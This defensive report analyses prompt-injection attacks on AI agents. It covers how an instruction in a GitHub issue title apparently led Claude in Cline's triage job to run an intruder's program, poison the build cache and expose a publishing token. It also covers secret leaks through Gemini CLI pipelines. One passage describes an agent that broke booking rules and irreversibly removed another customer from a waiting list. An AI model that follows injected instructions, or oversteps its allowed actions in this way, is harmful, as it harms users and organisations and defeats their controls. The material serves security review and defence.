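In December 2025, Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning software, described this problem under the name PromptPwnd. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports that it affected pipelines using Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's AI Inference, but only in certain configurations. By default, only people who can already change the repository can start Claude Code or Codex. Claude Code became vulnerable if maintainers let anyone start it, and Codex did if they also weakened a second safety setting. AI Inference was at risk if maintainers connected it to GitHub's MCP server.

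Aikido's most detailed test used the pipeline from Google's Gemini CLI repository, where an assistant sorted new issues. The researchers made a private copy with test credentials and submitted an issue containing an instruction. The model followed it and wrote the job's secrets into the text of the issue, which anyone could have read on the public repository. Google had allowed the assistant only four commands, which printed text or let it view, edit and comment on issues. This restriction didn't prevent the leak because editing issues is part of such an assistant's normal work.

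Daelman reports that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but doesn't name them or explain how Aikido confirmed each case. Aikido confirmed a route for an attack in only some of the pipelines it found, and some of the attacks required a collaborator's permissions. Aikido released rules for finding risky settings in pipeline files, which suggests it found many candidates by scanning. The figure is therefore better evidence that large companies used risky settings than that a stranger could have stolen secrets from all five.

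Google fixed its repository within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman doesn't mention changes by the other three vendors. In April 2026, Google also fixed a flaw in Gemini CLI itself, which GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates 10 out of 10 for severity. Aikido (2026) explains that Gemini CLI, when run in a pipeline, automatically trusted the project's folder and could load settings from it. VS Code asks the developer whether to trust a folder, but in a pipeline nobody is there to answer. In one mode, the assistant could also bypass its list of permitted tools.

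Anthropic had already warned in *Security* (2025) that opening Claude Code to everyone is "a significant security risk" and should be reserved for jobs with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. But according to the blog of Tenki, which sells a code-review tool, Anthropic's own example of an issue-sorting job used the open setting, and other projects copied it.

### How Cline's issue sorter could reach a release

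Cline added an issue-sorting job on 21 December 2025. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could then run shell commands. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The job could read the GitHub repository and edit issues, but it couldn't change the code. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the only secret directly exposed was Cline's key for Anthropic's service. A reviewer who applied David C's test to this job alone might have expected nothing worse than a stolen key and some vandalised issues.

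The limits on the job's permissions didn't cover the cache. Any job on the repository's main branch could save files there, and the nightly release job loaded software components from it by name. Willison explains that different jobs can use the same name. An intruder who got Claude to run a program could therefore save altered components under the name the release job used, and the release job would run them with access to its publishing tokens.

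This was the place assumption, applied between two parts of one system. Only the project's own jobs could have saved the files, so the release job treated them as safe. But one of those jobs now ran commands at a stranger's request. The release job contained no language model and never read the issue, so a reviewer looking for prompt injection would have had little reason to examine it. Apache's guidance describes a similar danger when a job with secrets follows one without them, and tells developers not to run untrusted code in the second job.

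GitHub had a partial safeguard, because a job couldn't overwrite a saved file and the issue-sorting job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes older files when the cache grows too large, so an intruder could fill it with junk and then save replacements. According to Khan, GitHub used to delete these files only once every 24 hours, but in November 2025 it began deleting them immediately, which made this kind of attack much easier. As with the licence that Tymshare gave Hardy's compiler, a change elsewhere had weakened an existing design.

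Cline's official releases didn't use the cache, but this gave them little protection. Cline published the nightly and official versions of its command-line program as one package on npm, a registry of JavaScript software, so a token that could publish either version could also publish the other.

### From the report to the release

Cline's advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), confirms the unauthorised release and its withdrawal but doesn't cover how the intruder got the token. The main sources for the earlier events are Rizwan, Khan and Michael Bargury, whose *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) draws on an AI agent's search of public records of GitHub activity.

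| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting job | Rizwan, Khan |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately. Cline doesn't act on the report or on three later messages | Rizwan, Khan |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an instruction for Claude in its title | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly release job fails in ways that suggest someone has tampered with the cache | Khan |
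| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the job within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token | Rizwan, Khan |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working credentials for Cline, and Khan warns the company | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens | Khan |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 | GitHub Advisory Database, Rizwan |
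| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a corrected version, then marks 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30 | GitHub Advisory Database |

The unauthorised release differed from the previous one only in its version number and a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Cline's editor extensions were not affected. Marking a version as deprecated warns people against it but doesn't delete it. The files were still available when Plate checked the next day (*Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, 2026).

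*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that developers and automated systems downloaded the release about 4,000 times. That is close to Cline's normal traffic, since the 418,545 downloads that Plate counted over 30 days average about 4,650 in eight hours. The number of people affected is unknown. Microsoft's threat researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is independent evidence that the script ran on real machines.

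Cline's advisory rates the severity as low. Likhith disagrees, because OpenClaw has broad access to the machine it runs on and can keep running in the background after the user removes Cline. But Plate points out that the release neither installed nor started that background service, so most of the dangers Likhith describes required a further step. The low rating is fair for what the release did, but it doesn't reflect that the intruder could have used the token to publish any program under Cline's name.

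### What the intruder is known to have done

Khan had tested the first step on a copy of Cline's repository. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, ran the program named in the issue's title, though Khan doesn't report how many attempts he made. He had used the cache technique successfully in other projects, but he didn't test the attack on Cline's own repository or take its tokens.

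The copy was public, so anyone could read Khan's test issues before he published his findings. The issue of 28 January closely followed Khan's wording, so Bargury concludes that the intruder found the test issues there. Khan says the same in a statement quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*.

Public records show that someone opened the issue, that the release job later failed, and that someone published version 2.3.0 with Cline's token, but the connections between these events are inferences. None of the three accounts includes a log showing that Claude followed the issue's instructions on Cline's repository or that the intruder's program altered the cache. The records also don't prove that the same person opened the issue and published the release. The Hacker News presents the full sequence as fact, whereas SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*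 notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the intruder stole the token. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the intruder "reportedly" used this route.

The inference is still strong. The failures began three days after the issue appeared, and Khan said they resembled those caused by a tool he had published for this technique. The anonymous sender claimed to have credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions, and Cline's nightly jobs held both sets of credentials.

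The intruder's purpose is less clear. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. That fits the evidence, since the same account had just probed a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, and the release installed nothing malicious. But the account no longer exists, and nobody has publicly identified its owner.

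### Which remedy would have stopped which step

Keeping Claude Code's default setting would have stopped the attack, because a stranger's issue could not have started the job. Cline has since removed the job. Rizwan says that any future automation will be read-only and have no shell access.

Khan recommended denying Claude a shell and permission to write files. Claude could still have followed the instruction in the title, but it could not have run the intruder's program. Aikido's test with Google's four permitted commands showed that this restriction isn't enough for a job that holds valuable secrets. Daelman also advises against letting such assistants write to issues. This would prevent them from publishing secrets there, but also from labeling issues or replying to the people who opened them, which is much of the reason for having an assistant.

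Cline no longer uses the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. This stops an attacker from getting from the issue-sorting job to the release job, whatever the model does, and adds only some build time. It was probably the least disruptive effective fix, since Cline could have made it while keeping its assistant.

Khan also proposed publishing nightly versions as a separate package, with credentials that work only for that package. An intruder could then still have stolen a token and harmed nightly users, but could not have replaced the official program.

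Revoking the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release eight days later. Cline checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. The company now tests whether the old credential still works. Acting on Khan's first report would have been better, because the report arrived almost four weeks before the intruder opened the issue.

Short-lived publishing rights would have made a stolen token useless by then. Under npm's trusted publishing, a pipeline job can publish only while it runs, and the registry records which job and source code version produced the release. Plate and Likhith found that Cline already published this way, but npm still accepted the old long-lived token. Version 2.3.0 lacked the usual record, and Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged it within 14 minutes. Cline has now stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

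This remedy works against someone who steals a token and uses it later. But an intruder whose code was running in the nightly job could have used that job's temporary permission to publish immediately. The release would then have carried a genuine record that it came from Cline's own pipeline.

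## How to re-examine a tool's assumptions about its caller

A review of Cline's issue-sorting job alone would have missed its link to the release job. The reviewers would also have had to ask who could write the text that the assistant read, and which other jobs used the files it saved. A company can ask the same questions about any tool before giving an agent access to it, in this order:

1. List what each agent can reach, including effects it can trigger indirectly.
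2. List everything the agent reads, and who can write there.
3. Write down what each tool assumes about its caller, using its documentation, its code and its position on the network.
4. Ask whether each assumption would still hold if an outsider chose the arguments.
5. Decide whether to withdraw the tool, narrow it, split it, isolate it or add a check.
6. Repeat the review whenever someone adds a tool or a source.

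The first two steps concern the agent and come before any inspection of the tool's code, because the code doesn't show who can influence a call.

### An invented refund function

The refund office example is invented, including the details added here. A shop's support staff issue refunds through an internal function with three arguments: the customer, the amount and the destination account. The function takes a destination because staff sometimes have to send money to a new account when a customer's card has expired or their bank account has closed. The shop now lets an AI assistant that reads customers' tickets call this function.

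Nobody wrote a threat model for the function, but the review team can reconstruct one. The function protects the company's money from outsiders, who can't reach the internal network. It trusts every support worker who has signed in. The finance department reads each month's refunds in case a worker is dishonest.

The team starts by listing the assistant's nine tools for making changes. These let the assistant issue a refund, reply to a customer, set a ticket's status, add an internal note, edit a customer's record, cancel an order, send a replacement, book a courier and issue a discount code.

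The names of these tools don't reveal all their effects. For example, when a ticket's status changes to "goodwill approved", a nightly job pays the customer a small sum. An assistant without the refund function could still pay customers by setting that status, much as Marzouk's agents started programs by saving a file. The team can find such effects by checking which other programs read what the assistant writes.

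The list should also include tools that nobody approved. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends keeping an inventory of all MCP agents and tools, and scanning the organisation's network for servers that someone installed without permission.

Next, the team lists what the assistant reads. Outsiders can write in six of these sources: ticket messages, attachments, free-text fields in customer profiles, gift messages on orders, product reviews, and delivery notes from a courier company. Most of this text is stored in the company's own database, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for internal information.

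The team then looks for the function's assumptions about its caller. According to its documentation, the function is for support staff. The team finds the other assumptions in the code, the network settings and the way people use the function.

| Assumption | Where the team finds it | If an outsider chose the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The function accepts requests only from the internal network | Fails, because the assistant is on that network and reads text from outside it |
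| Identity | The log records the signed-in clerk as the person who approved the refund | Fails, because the clerk may have asked only for a summary of the ticket |
| Argument | The code checks that the customer exists and the amount is above zero, but accepts any destination | Fails, because the outsider could choose their own account and a large amount |
| Attention | A clerk reads the complaint before filling in the form, and finance reviews refunds monthly | Fails, because the clerk may never see the call and finance sees it after the money has gone |

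SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, suggests that a team instead ask, for every write operation, whether the tool verifies that the user requested the action or only that the agent may call it. This test identifies the same weakness but is harder to apply to the refund function, because a clerk who tells the assistant to "deal with this morning's tickets" has asked for refunds in general without specifying any. By contrast, the team can work out from the code alone what an outsider could do with the arguments.

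### Choosing a remedy

The company could remove the assistant's access to the function and have staff issue the refunds. The assistant could still sort tickets and draft replies. This is the safest choice, but it leaves staff doing the work the company most wanted to automate.

The company could instead split the operation. Kale recommends that an agent only draft a high-impact action, and that a second call carry it out after checking that the draft is recent and, if necessary, that a person has approved it. The company could also split the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests separate roles for reading and acting, with strict controls on what passes between them. If the reading agent passes on the customer's own words, the hostile instruction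 still reaches the acting agent. Passing only an order number and an amount leaves much less room for such an instruction.

The team narrows the function so that the model sets only the amount. The software around the model takes the customer from the open ticket, as in Quarkslab's shorter fix, and the function looks up the destination in that customer's record. Because the destination is no longer an argument, text in a ticket can't change it through this function. The function also rejects any amount greater than the customer's total spending minus earlier refunds.

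A customer can still persuade the assistant to grant a refund they don't deserve. But they can get back only their own money, and it goes to an account the company already associates with them. Before the change, anyone who could open a ticket might have sent a much larger sum to any account. The company can accept the remaining loss or have a clerk approve refunds above a certain amount.

The new design relies on the customer record being correct, so the team has to check who can change it. One of the assistant's other tools edits customer records. A hostile ticket could make the assistant put the attacker's bank account in another customer's record, and that customer's next refund would go to the attacker even if the refund itself was legitimate. Kale describes a similar attack, in which an agent changes a customer's email address to the attacker's and then triggers a password reset. The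 team therefore prevents the record-editing tool from changing payment details and the assistant from setting the status "goodwill approved".

Staff still need to pay customers whose cards have expired, so they keep the old function. It now requires a credential that the assistant doesn't have.

### When to repeat the review

The company might later let the assistant read messages from social media, or give it a tool for closing accounts. Either change could undermine a decision that was sound when the team made it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that evaluated its procurement agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Other agents came to rely on it, and an attacker who compromised a minor tool in its workflow could approve payments.

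A server update is another reason to repeat the review. According to the NSA, an MCP server that users have already approved can often gain new capabilities without further approval. The agency describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it with a hostile instruction after its second use. The agent exposed the user's messages even though the trusted server had not changed. A new use for an old tool is also a reason to repeat the review. The NSA gives the example of a weather service that someone later adapts to handle information about people at a location.

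### Why reviewing one tool at a time is not enough

The refund office has six sources open to outsiders and nine tools that act, which makes 54 pairs to consider. Each pair is a possible route from an outsider's text to an action. One more source adds nine pairs, and one more tool adds six.

This count leaves out sequences of actions. If the assistant uses two different tools one after the other, there are 72 possible sequences for each source, or 432 in total. The attack on another customer's record is one of them. Reviewing each tool separately could miss this attack, because the record-editing tool pays nobody and the new refund function pays only the account on record.

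Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, makes the same point about MCP servers. Users often combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. A tool for searching email, for example, is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. In a demonstration the post cites, a calendar server brought in an instruction from a hostile calendar entry, but the agent needed a tool for running code to do serious damage.

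The team doesn't need to examine every pair separately. If a tool is safe no matter who chooses its arguments, all six of its pairs are safe. If the company stops the assistant from reading product reviews, nine pairs disappear. The team can also group sources by who writes in them. Any customer can write in five of the six, and the courier company writes in the other, which leaves two groups and 18 pairs. The team still needs to check sequences of tool calls wherever one tool changes something that another relies on.

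### The lethal trifecta

Two well-known rules shorten the review further by applying to the whole session. The older is the lethal trifecta from the GitHub case, which Willison described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) as the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The team need only check whether an agent combines all three, however many tools it has.

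The refund assistant has all three, since it reads customers' records and tickets and can reply to customers. Taking away its ability to reply may not be enough to prevent external communication. Willison points out that data can leave in many other ways, including a request for an image or a link that a user clicks. The assistant could also put another customer's address in the note it sends with a replacement parcel. The team therefore can't find every route for external communication by looking for tools with "send" in their names.

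The trifecta also misses harms other than data theft. If the team closed every route for data to leave but kept the old refund function, an attacker could still have a refund sent to their own account without learning anything private. Willison acknowledges this limit in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he welcomes a broader rule from Meta.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

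- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a record or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously and needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

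The old refund function fails this test, because the assistant reads tickets, has access to a payment system and can move money. Meta describes three ways to repair an email agent with the same problem, and each could be adapted here. The company could let the assistant read only text from trusted people, but that would be useless for customer support. It could confine the assistant to a test system with no real customers, but that would be useful only for training. Or a clerk could approve each payment, which would keep the service running but rely on the clerk's attention. Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval doesn't suit some background tasks.

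The redesigned function has the same three properties as the old one, so the rule doesn't separate them unless the team counts the new function's limits as reliable validation. Both shortcuts are based on what an agent can do in general, but the two refund functions differ in their arguments. The shortcuts can help a team decide which agents to review first, but they can't show whether a redesign has worked.

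The Rule of Two also permits some harmful combinations. Soon after praising it, Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can do damage even without access to sensitive systems or private data. For example, an assistant that reads tickets and issues discount codes might have no access to anything the company considers sensitive, yet a customer could get it to issue hundreds of codes. Whether the rule permits a combination also depends on which systems the team calls sensitive, and clerks who use the refund function all day might consider it ordinary office software.

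Applying the rule to one session at a time also misses attacks that span sessions. One session might read a hostile ticket and copy its instruction into an internal note. A later session that reads only internal notes might then follow the instruction and issue a refund. Both sessions seem to comply, because the first has no access to the payment system and the second appears to have no untrusted input. The Frontier Model Forum warns that hostile instructions can persist in an agent's memory and reappear in later decisions. The refund team would have to count the notes as a seventh source, which brings the total to 63 pairs.

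Neither shortcut is meant to catch an agent's own mistakes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that, while trying to do what its user had asked, reserved gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo the removal. The argument test in step four could help, because a booking system that stopped hostile callers from removing other customers would also have stopped the assistant.

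### What published guidance asks of tool authors

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* in December 2025. It lists the most serious risks for teams that build or deploy agents. The first is an attacker changing an agent's goal. The second is tool misuse, which Auth0, a company that sells login software, summarises as an agent using a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. The refund team's problem is an example of tool misuse. Aviatrix, a network-security company, concludes that an agent's tools deserve as much scrutiny as a privileged user's account.

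The MCP specification puts more weight on consent. The November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires the agent's software to obtain the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, and advises treating every tool as capable of running arbitrary code. But the specification's draft states that the protocol can't enforce these principles. The July 2026 revision requires servers to validate inputs and control access, so the claim in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) that the specification has no binding security requirements is too strong for that revision. The revision's requirements are general, though, and don't specify that a refund function should send money only to a destination that belongs to the customer.

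MCP also lets tool authors add labels, called annotations, that mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems. The agent's software should assume the worst about a tool without labels and not rely on labels from an untrusted server. The project's blog post describes annotations as hints and recommends enforcing safety by other means.

Even a label chosen in good faith might not help the refund office. The post advises authors to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds something. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so the tool's author could reasonably choose that label, and the agent's software might then skip a warning. Labels also help only if people use them. About 17 percent of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, which the post calls the closest working example of filtering tools by label.

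The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is more cautious about what agents should do. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which probably excludes paying refunds. It also recommends checking permissions at every call. In one of its scenarios, which resembles the refund office, an agent sorts support tickets, and an attacker compromises a scheduling component that the organisation added without a thorough review. The agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, and the attacker eventually reaches the agents that handle refunds.

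Checking permissions at every call would help in that scenario but not with the old refund function, because the clerk is allowed to issue refunds. The NSA's advice is closer to what the function needs. The agency recommends testing every call's arguments against expected ranges and the context in which the tool will use them. It also recommends blocking or restricting arguments whose source is unclear or may be a user. Under that rule, the function should not accept an account number copied from a ticket.

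| Guidance | Main readers | Request most relevant to the refund function | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Teams that build or deploy agents | Treat misuse of legitimate tools as a major risk | The team puts the function on its list for review |
| MCP specification | Developers of agent software and servers | Obtain consent before each call and validate inputs | A clerk approves each refund |
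| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Use agents only for low-risk tasks and check permissions at every call | Staff keep issuing refunds themselves |
| NSA | Organisations that use MCP, and developers | Test arguments in context and restrict those from uncertain sources | The function rejects a destination taken from a ticket |

These documents use "confused deputy" for different problems. The Model Context Protocol's security guide applies the term to attacks on proxy servers, which pass requests on to another service. The Australian Signals Directorate uses it for cases where a user with few privileges manipulates an agent with many. Kale uses it for an agent that follows hidden instructions in a document. A developer who has dealt with the problem described in one document might wrongly conclude that the others are covered.

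They also direct most of their advice to people who build or run agents. The person who wrote the refund function years earlier, for a form that clerks fill in, is unlikely to read any of it. The Frontier Model Forum lists tool providers among those who share responsibility for security, but it only describes what they supply, while it gives developers and deployers specific tasks.

### Does following the guidance reduce harm?

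The evidence so far concerns individual measures. Kale cites VIGIL, a framework that verifies an agent's actions before committing to them and reduced successful attacks by more than 22 percent compared with other recent defences. That figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show the effect of following a whole set of recommendations. The NSA supports its advice with descriptions of real flaws and demonstrations, and Meta uses hypothetical agents. Neither compares organisations that followed the advice with those that didn't.

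Such a comparison would be difficult. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, found no comprehensive framework for understanding how these threats arise across the protocol's many independent servers. The government agencies also regard the field as immature. In their joint guidance, as quoted by the AI company TinyFish, they advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods and standards improve.

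Some recommendations don't need a field trial. If a function has no destination argument, a model can't supply a destination, and a developer can confirm this by reading the code. Meta's claim that its rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of risks has similar support when a team removes one of the three properties. It has much less support when the team keeps all three and relies on a clerk's approval, because the result then depends on how carefully the clerk reads. Companies that want evidence that approval works could test how often staff reject harmful requests.

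### Who pays for the change

In the invented shop, the developer who wrote the refund function has left. Finance depends on the function's records, support staff use it every day, and another team connected the assistant to it. The joint guidance recommends that an organisation's policies define who owns the risks of its agents, but that doesn't settle who should repair an old tool.

The team that connects the agent should probably pay for the review, because its decision changed who could influence the function. But that team may not understand the code well enough to change it safely, so someone who knows the function should confirm the list of assumptions. If nobody can, the company doesn't know what it is giving the assistant, and withdrawing the function is sensible. The same applies to outside software that its developers have abandoned. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no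 longer have active maintainers.

Changing the old function may take a lot of work even when it has an owner. Other programs may call it with all three arguments, and each of those programs would need testing. The NSA says developers can add most of its recommended controls with ordinary software such as proxies and sandboxes. The refund team could write a small program that accepts an amount from the assistant, looks up the customer and destination, and calls the old function. Nothing would change for staff or other programs. This works only if the assistant can't reach the old function directly, so the new program needs its own credential, and the network must block any other route.

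Such a wrapper usually takes less work than changing the original function when one agent needs a small part of a complicated tool. If several teams each write their own, they have to maintain all of them, and one may leave out a protection, as the Git server did when it accepted files from outside the repository. Changing the original function may then be easier.

A sandbox takes even less work when the task doesn't need whatever the attacker wants, as with the container for MarkItDown's server. But a refund function has to pay out money, and running it in a container doesn't make the payments safer. The closest equivalent would be a separate account with a small daily balance, which limits the total loss but doesn't prevent individual thefts.

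Someone also has to turn sandboxes on and configure them. Sophos, a security company, reports that OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in separate containers, but only if the user chooses that option. According to OpenClaw's documentation, this is "not a perfect security boundary".

The joint guidance suggests another way to save money, by considering whether the task needs an agent at all. Most of the shop's refunds might come from customers returning recent orders. An ordinary web form could let them select the order and receive the money in the account on record. The company would then need the assistant only for unusual complaints, which are also the ones where it makes most sense for a clerk to decide.

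## Checks that do not rely on the caller's good faith

The refund team could remove the destination argument because the shop already had each customer's account on record. Many tools need such an argument, such as the recipient of an email or the payee of a payment, and often the model has to supply it. Something other than the model must then decide whether each call may run.

Researchers and vendors have built checks that determine whether a tool may run with the particular values it is given, checks that establish who is acting for whom, and checks that trace where the values came from. A harmful call can pass any one of these, so a company needs to know what its own check covers.

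### Offering a tool and authorising a call

An agent's developer chooses which tools the model can use. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating and contrasts it with per-call authorisation, which happens each time the model proposes a call. A shop that gives its agent a refund tool has decided that the agent may issue refunds, but not that it may send €900 to an account number from a customer's ticket. The tool's schema can reject an amount written in words, but not an attacker's account number, which has the same form as a customer's.

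Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three products for building agents. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools or actions to offer an agent, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running the tool.

LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks the form of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these don't block it. LlamaIndex works similarly. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and Stripe's restricted keys limit which kinds of operation an agent can perform. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, customer or price the model supplies.

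These are design choices, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim they are bugs. A framework's developers can't know which accounts a particular shop pays, so they leave authorisation to the people who use the framework, as MarkItDown's developers do. They could still make the gap harder to overlook, for example by having the framework block a payment tool until someone has written a policy for it. The audit covered specific versions of public code, but not Stripe's hosted MCP server, which may have further checks.

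The missing check matters only if models attempt harmful calls. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60 percent of trials on average, compared with 19 percent for the 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never attempted it, to GPT-4o-mini, which attempted it every time, and some flagship models attempted it much more often than the flagship average.

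The wording of the hostile text also mattered. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28 percent of trials when the instruction was crude, and in every trial when the text presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. These figures count attempts, because the test environment blocked any real effect. One author wrote all the scenarios for this comparison, and each scenario lasted a single turn, so the percentages don't show how often a deployed agent would fail.

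### A changed payout account

Mellafe Zuvic also built a per-call check, ScopeGate, which sits between the model and its tools and contains no language model. In the main demonstration, an agent handles payments for a merchant. The researcher fixed the agent's output in advance to represent a model that hostile text had misled. The agent proposes to change the account that receives the merchant's money to one belonging to an attacker. ScopeGate puts a call through these stages:

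1. It checks that the policy covers the tool. The policy lists the tool for changing the payout account, so the call continues. ScopeGate would refuse an unlisted tool.
2. It compares restricted arguments with their allowed values. The policy lists one verified account, and the model has proposed another, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
3. For a payment or refund, it checks that the amount is an ordinary number between zero and a fixed limit.
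4. For tools that need protection against repeats, it requires a key that identifies the operation. Trusted software supplies this key, and a payment service can use it to recognise a second request for the same payment.
5. It allows only calls that have passed every applicable stage. If the check itself fails with an error, it refuses the call.

In an early version, the third stage refused amounts above the limit but let through the special value "not a number", because a comparison never finds it to be above any limit. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is within the range. Like the repaired Git server, it defines what a valid value is instead of looking for known bad ones.

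The list of verified accounts must come from the merchant's staff or another source that the model can't influence. If the model could add an account to the list, the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the list too. Mellafe Zuvic applies this requirement strictly and excludes any policy derived from a model's output, even one prepared in advance.

LangChain's default code made the payout change, while ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get past it, which included look-alike characters, altered tool names and malformed amounts. In an adaptive test, another model received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

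The same person wrote the check and the prepared attacks, and the payments were simulated. The check should always refuse an account that isn't on the list, so the attack tests mainly show that the code has no obvious mistakes. The ten legitimate calls are much weaker evidence. Even if they were a random sample, a check that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about one time in ten. They also don't show how much work it takes to keep a policy up to date. When a merchant really changes banks, someone will have to confirm the request and add the new account.

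ScopeGate checks each argument only against its own list, so it allows some harmful combinations. Suppose a shop lists the accounts of 200 customers. An agent could send one customer's refund to another customer's account, because both values are on their lists. The limit on amounts applies to each call separately, so an attacker could also obtain several refunds just below the limit. A company can add rules that connect the arguments or count earlier payments, but then it has to write and maintain a more complicated policy.

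A per-call check also covers only the calls that pass through it. In Marzouk's attacks on code editors, the agent's call saved a file in a permitted folder, and the editor then started a program without another tool call. To prevent this, the policy would have to restrict what the agent writes in settings files as well as where it saves them.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

A hosting service can't determine from a reviewer's ordinary token whether the reviewer or an agent sent the request. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, describes how a program can exchange one token for another. The new, delegated token can name the reviewer as its subject and, in a field called the actor claim, the agent acting for them.

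The service can then give the agent fewer rights than the user. For example, it could let the reviewer open any wiki page but restrict the review agent to pages in the project under review. An administrator could also see in the service's logs which actions came through the agent, and could cut off the agent without locking out the user.

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, marks requests that arrive through its own MCP servers, and customers can write access rules that test for the marker. A company could let an engineer delete a database directly but refuse the same deletion when it comes through one of those servers. The marker doesn't cover an agent that reaches AWS another way, such as by running commands in a terminal. NIST, the US standards institute, proposed a project in 2026 on how organisations can identify agents, control what they may do and record their actions.

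The information in a delegated token can all be correct and still leave out the attacker. In Manifold's Azure DevOps demonstration, a delegated token would have correctly identified the reviewer and the review agent, but not the contractor whose hidden comment prompted the request. The token would have been identical if the reviewer had asked the agent to open the same wiki page.

Recording a longer chain doesn't solve this. Under RFC 8693, a token can list earlier actors, but a service must ignore them when it decides on access. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, an inbox agent passed a stranger's payment request to a finance agent. A delegated token could list both agents, but the payment service would base its decision on the user and the finance agent. Even the full list would not include the stranger, who wrote the email but was not an actor.

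*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLocate, a system that tries to recover the missing information from inside the model. When a language model writes a tool call, it gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of its input. AttnLocate uses a small trained network to estimate from these weights which passage guided the call. It then looks up who supplied that passage and checks whether they have enough authority for the action. In the Azure DevOps case, it would ideally trace the wiki request to the contractor's description.

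Across ten agent configurations, AttnLocate caught 93.4 percent of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of legitimate ones. If one call in a thousand were malicious, that would mean about 67 false alarms for every attack. AttnLocate also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. It could help investigators find the text that led to a suspicious call, but it would be risky for a service to rely on this kind of estimate to authorise payments.

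### Labels that follow a value

Establishing where an email address came from is easier than explaining why a model used it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. A provenance check can avoid both questions by testing only whether a value came from an acceptable source.

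*Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside text. CaMeL tracks the source of each value, and ordinary code checks that source before passing the value to a sensitive tool.

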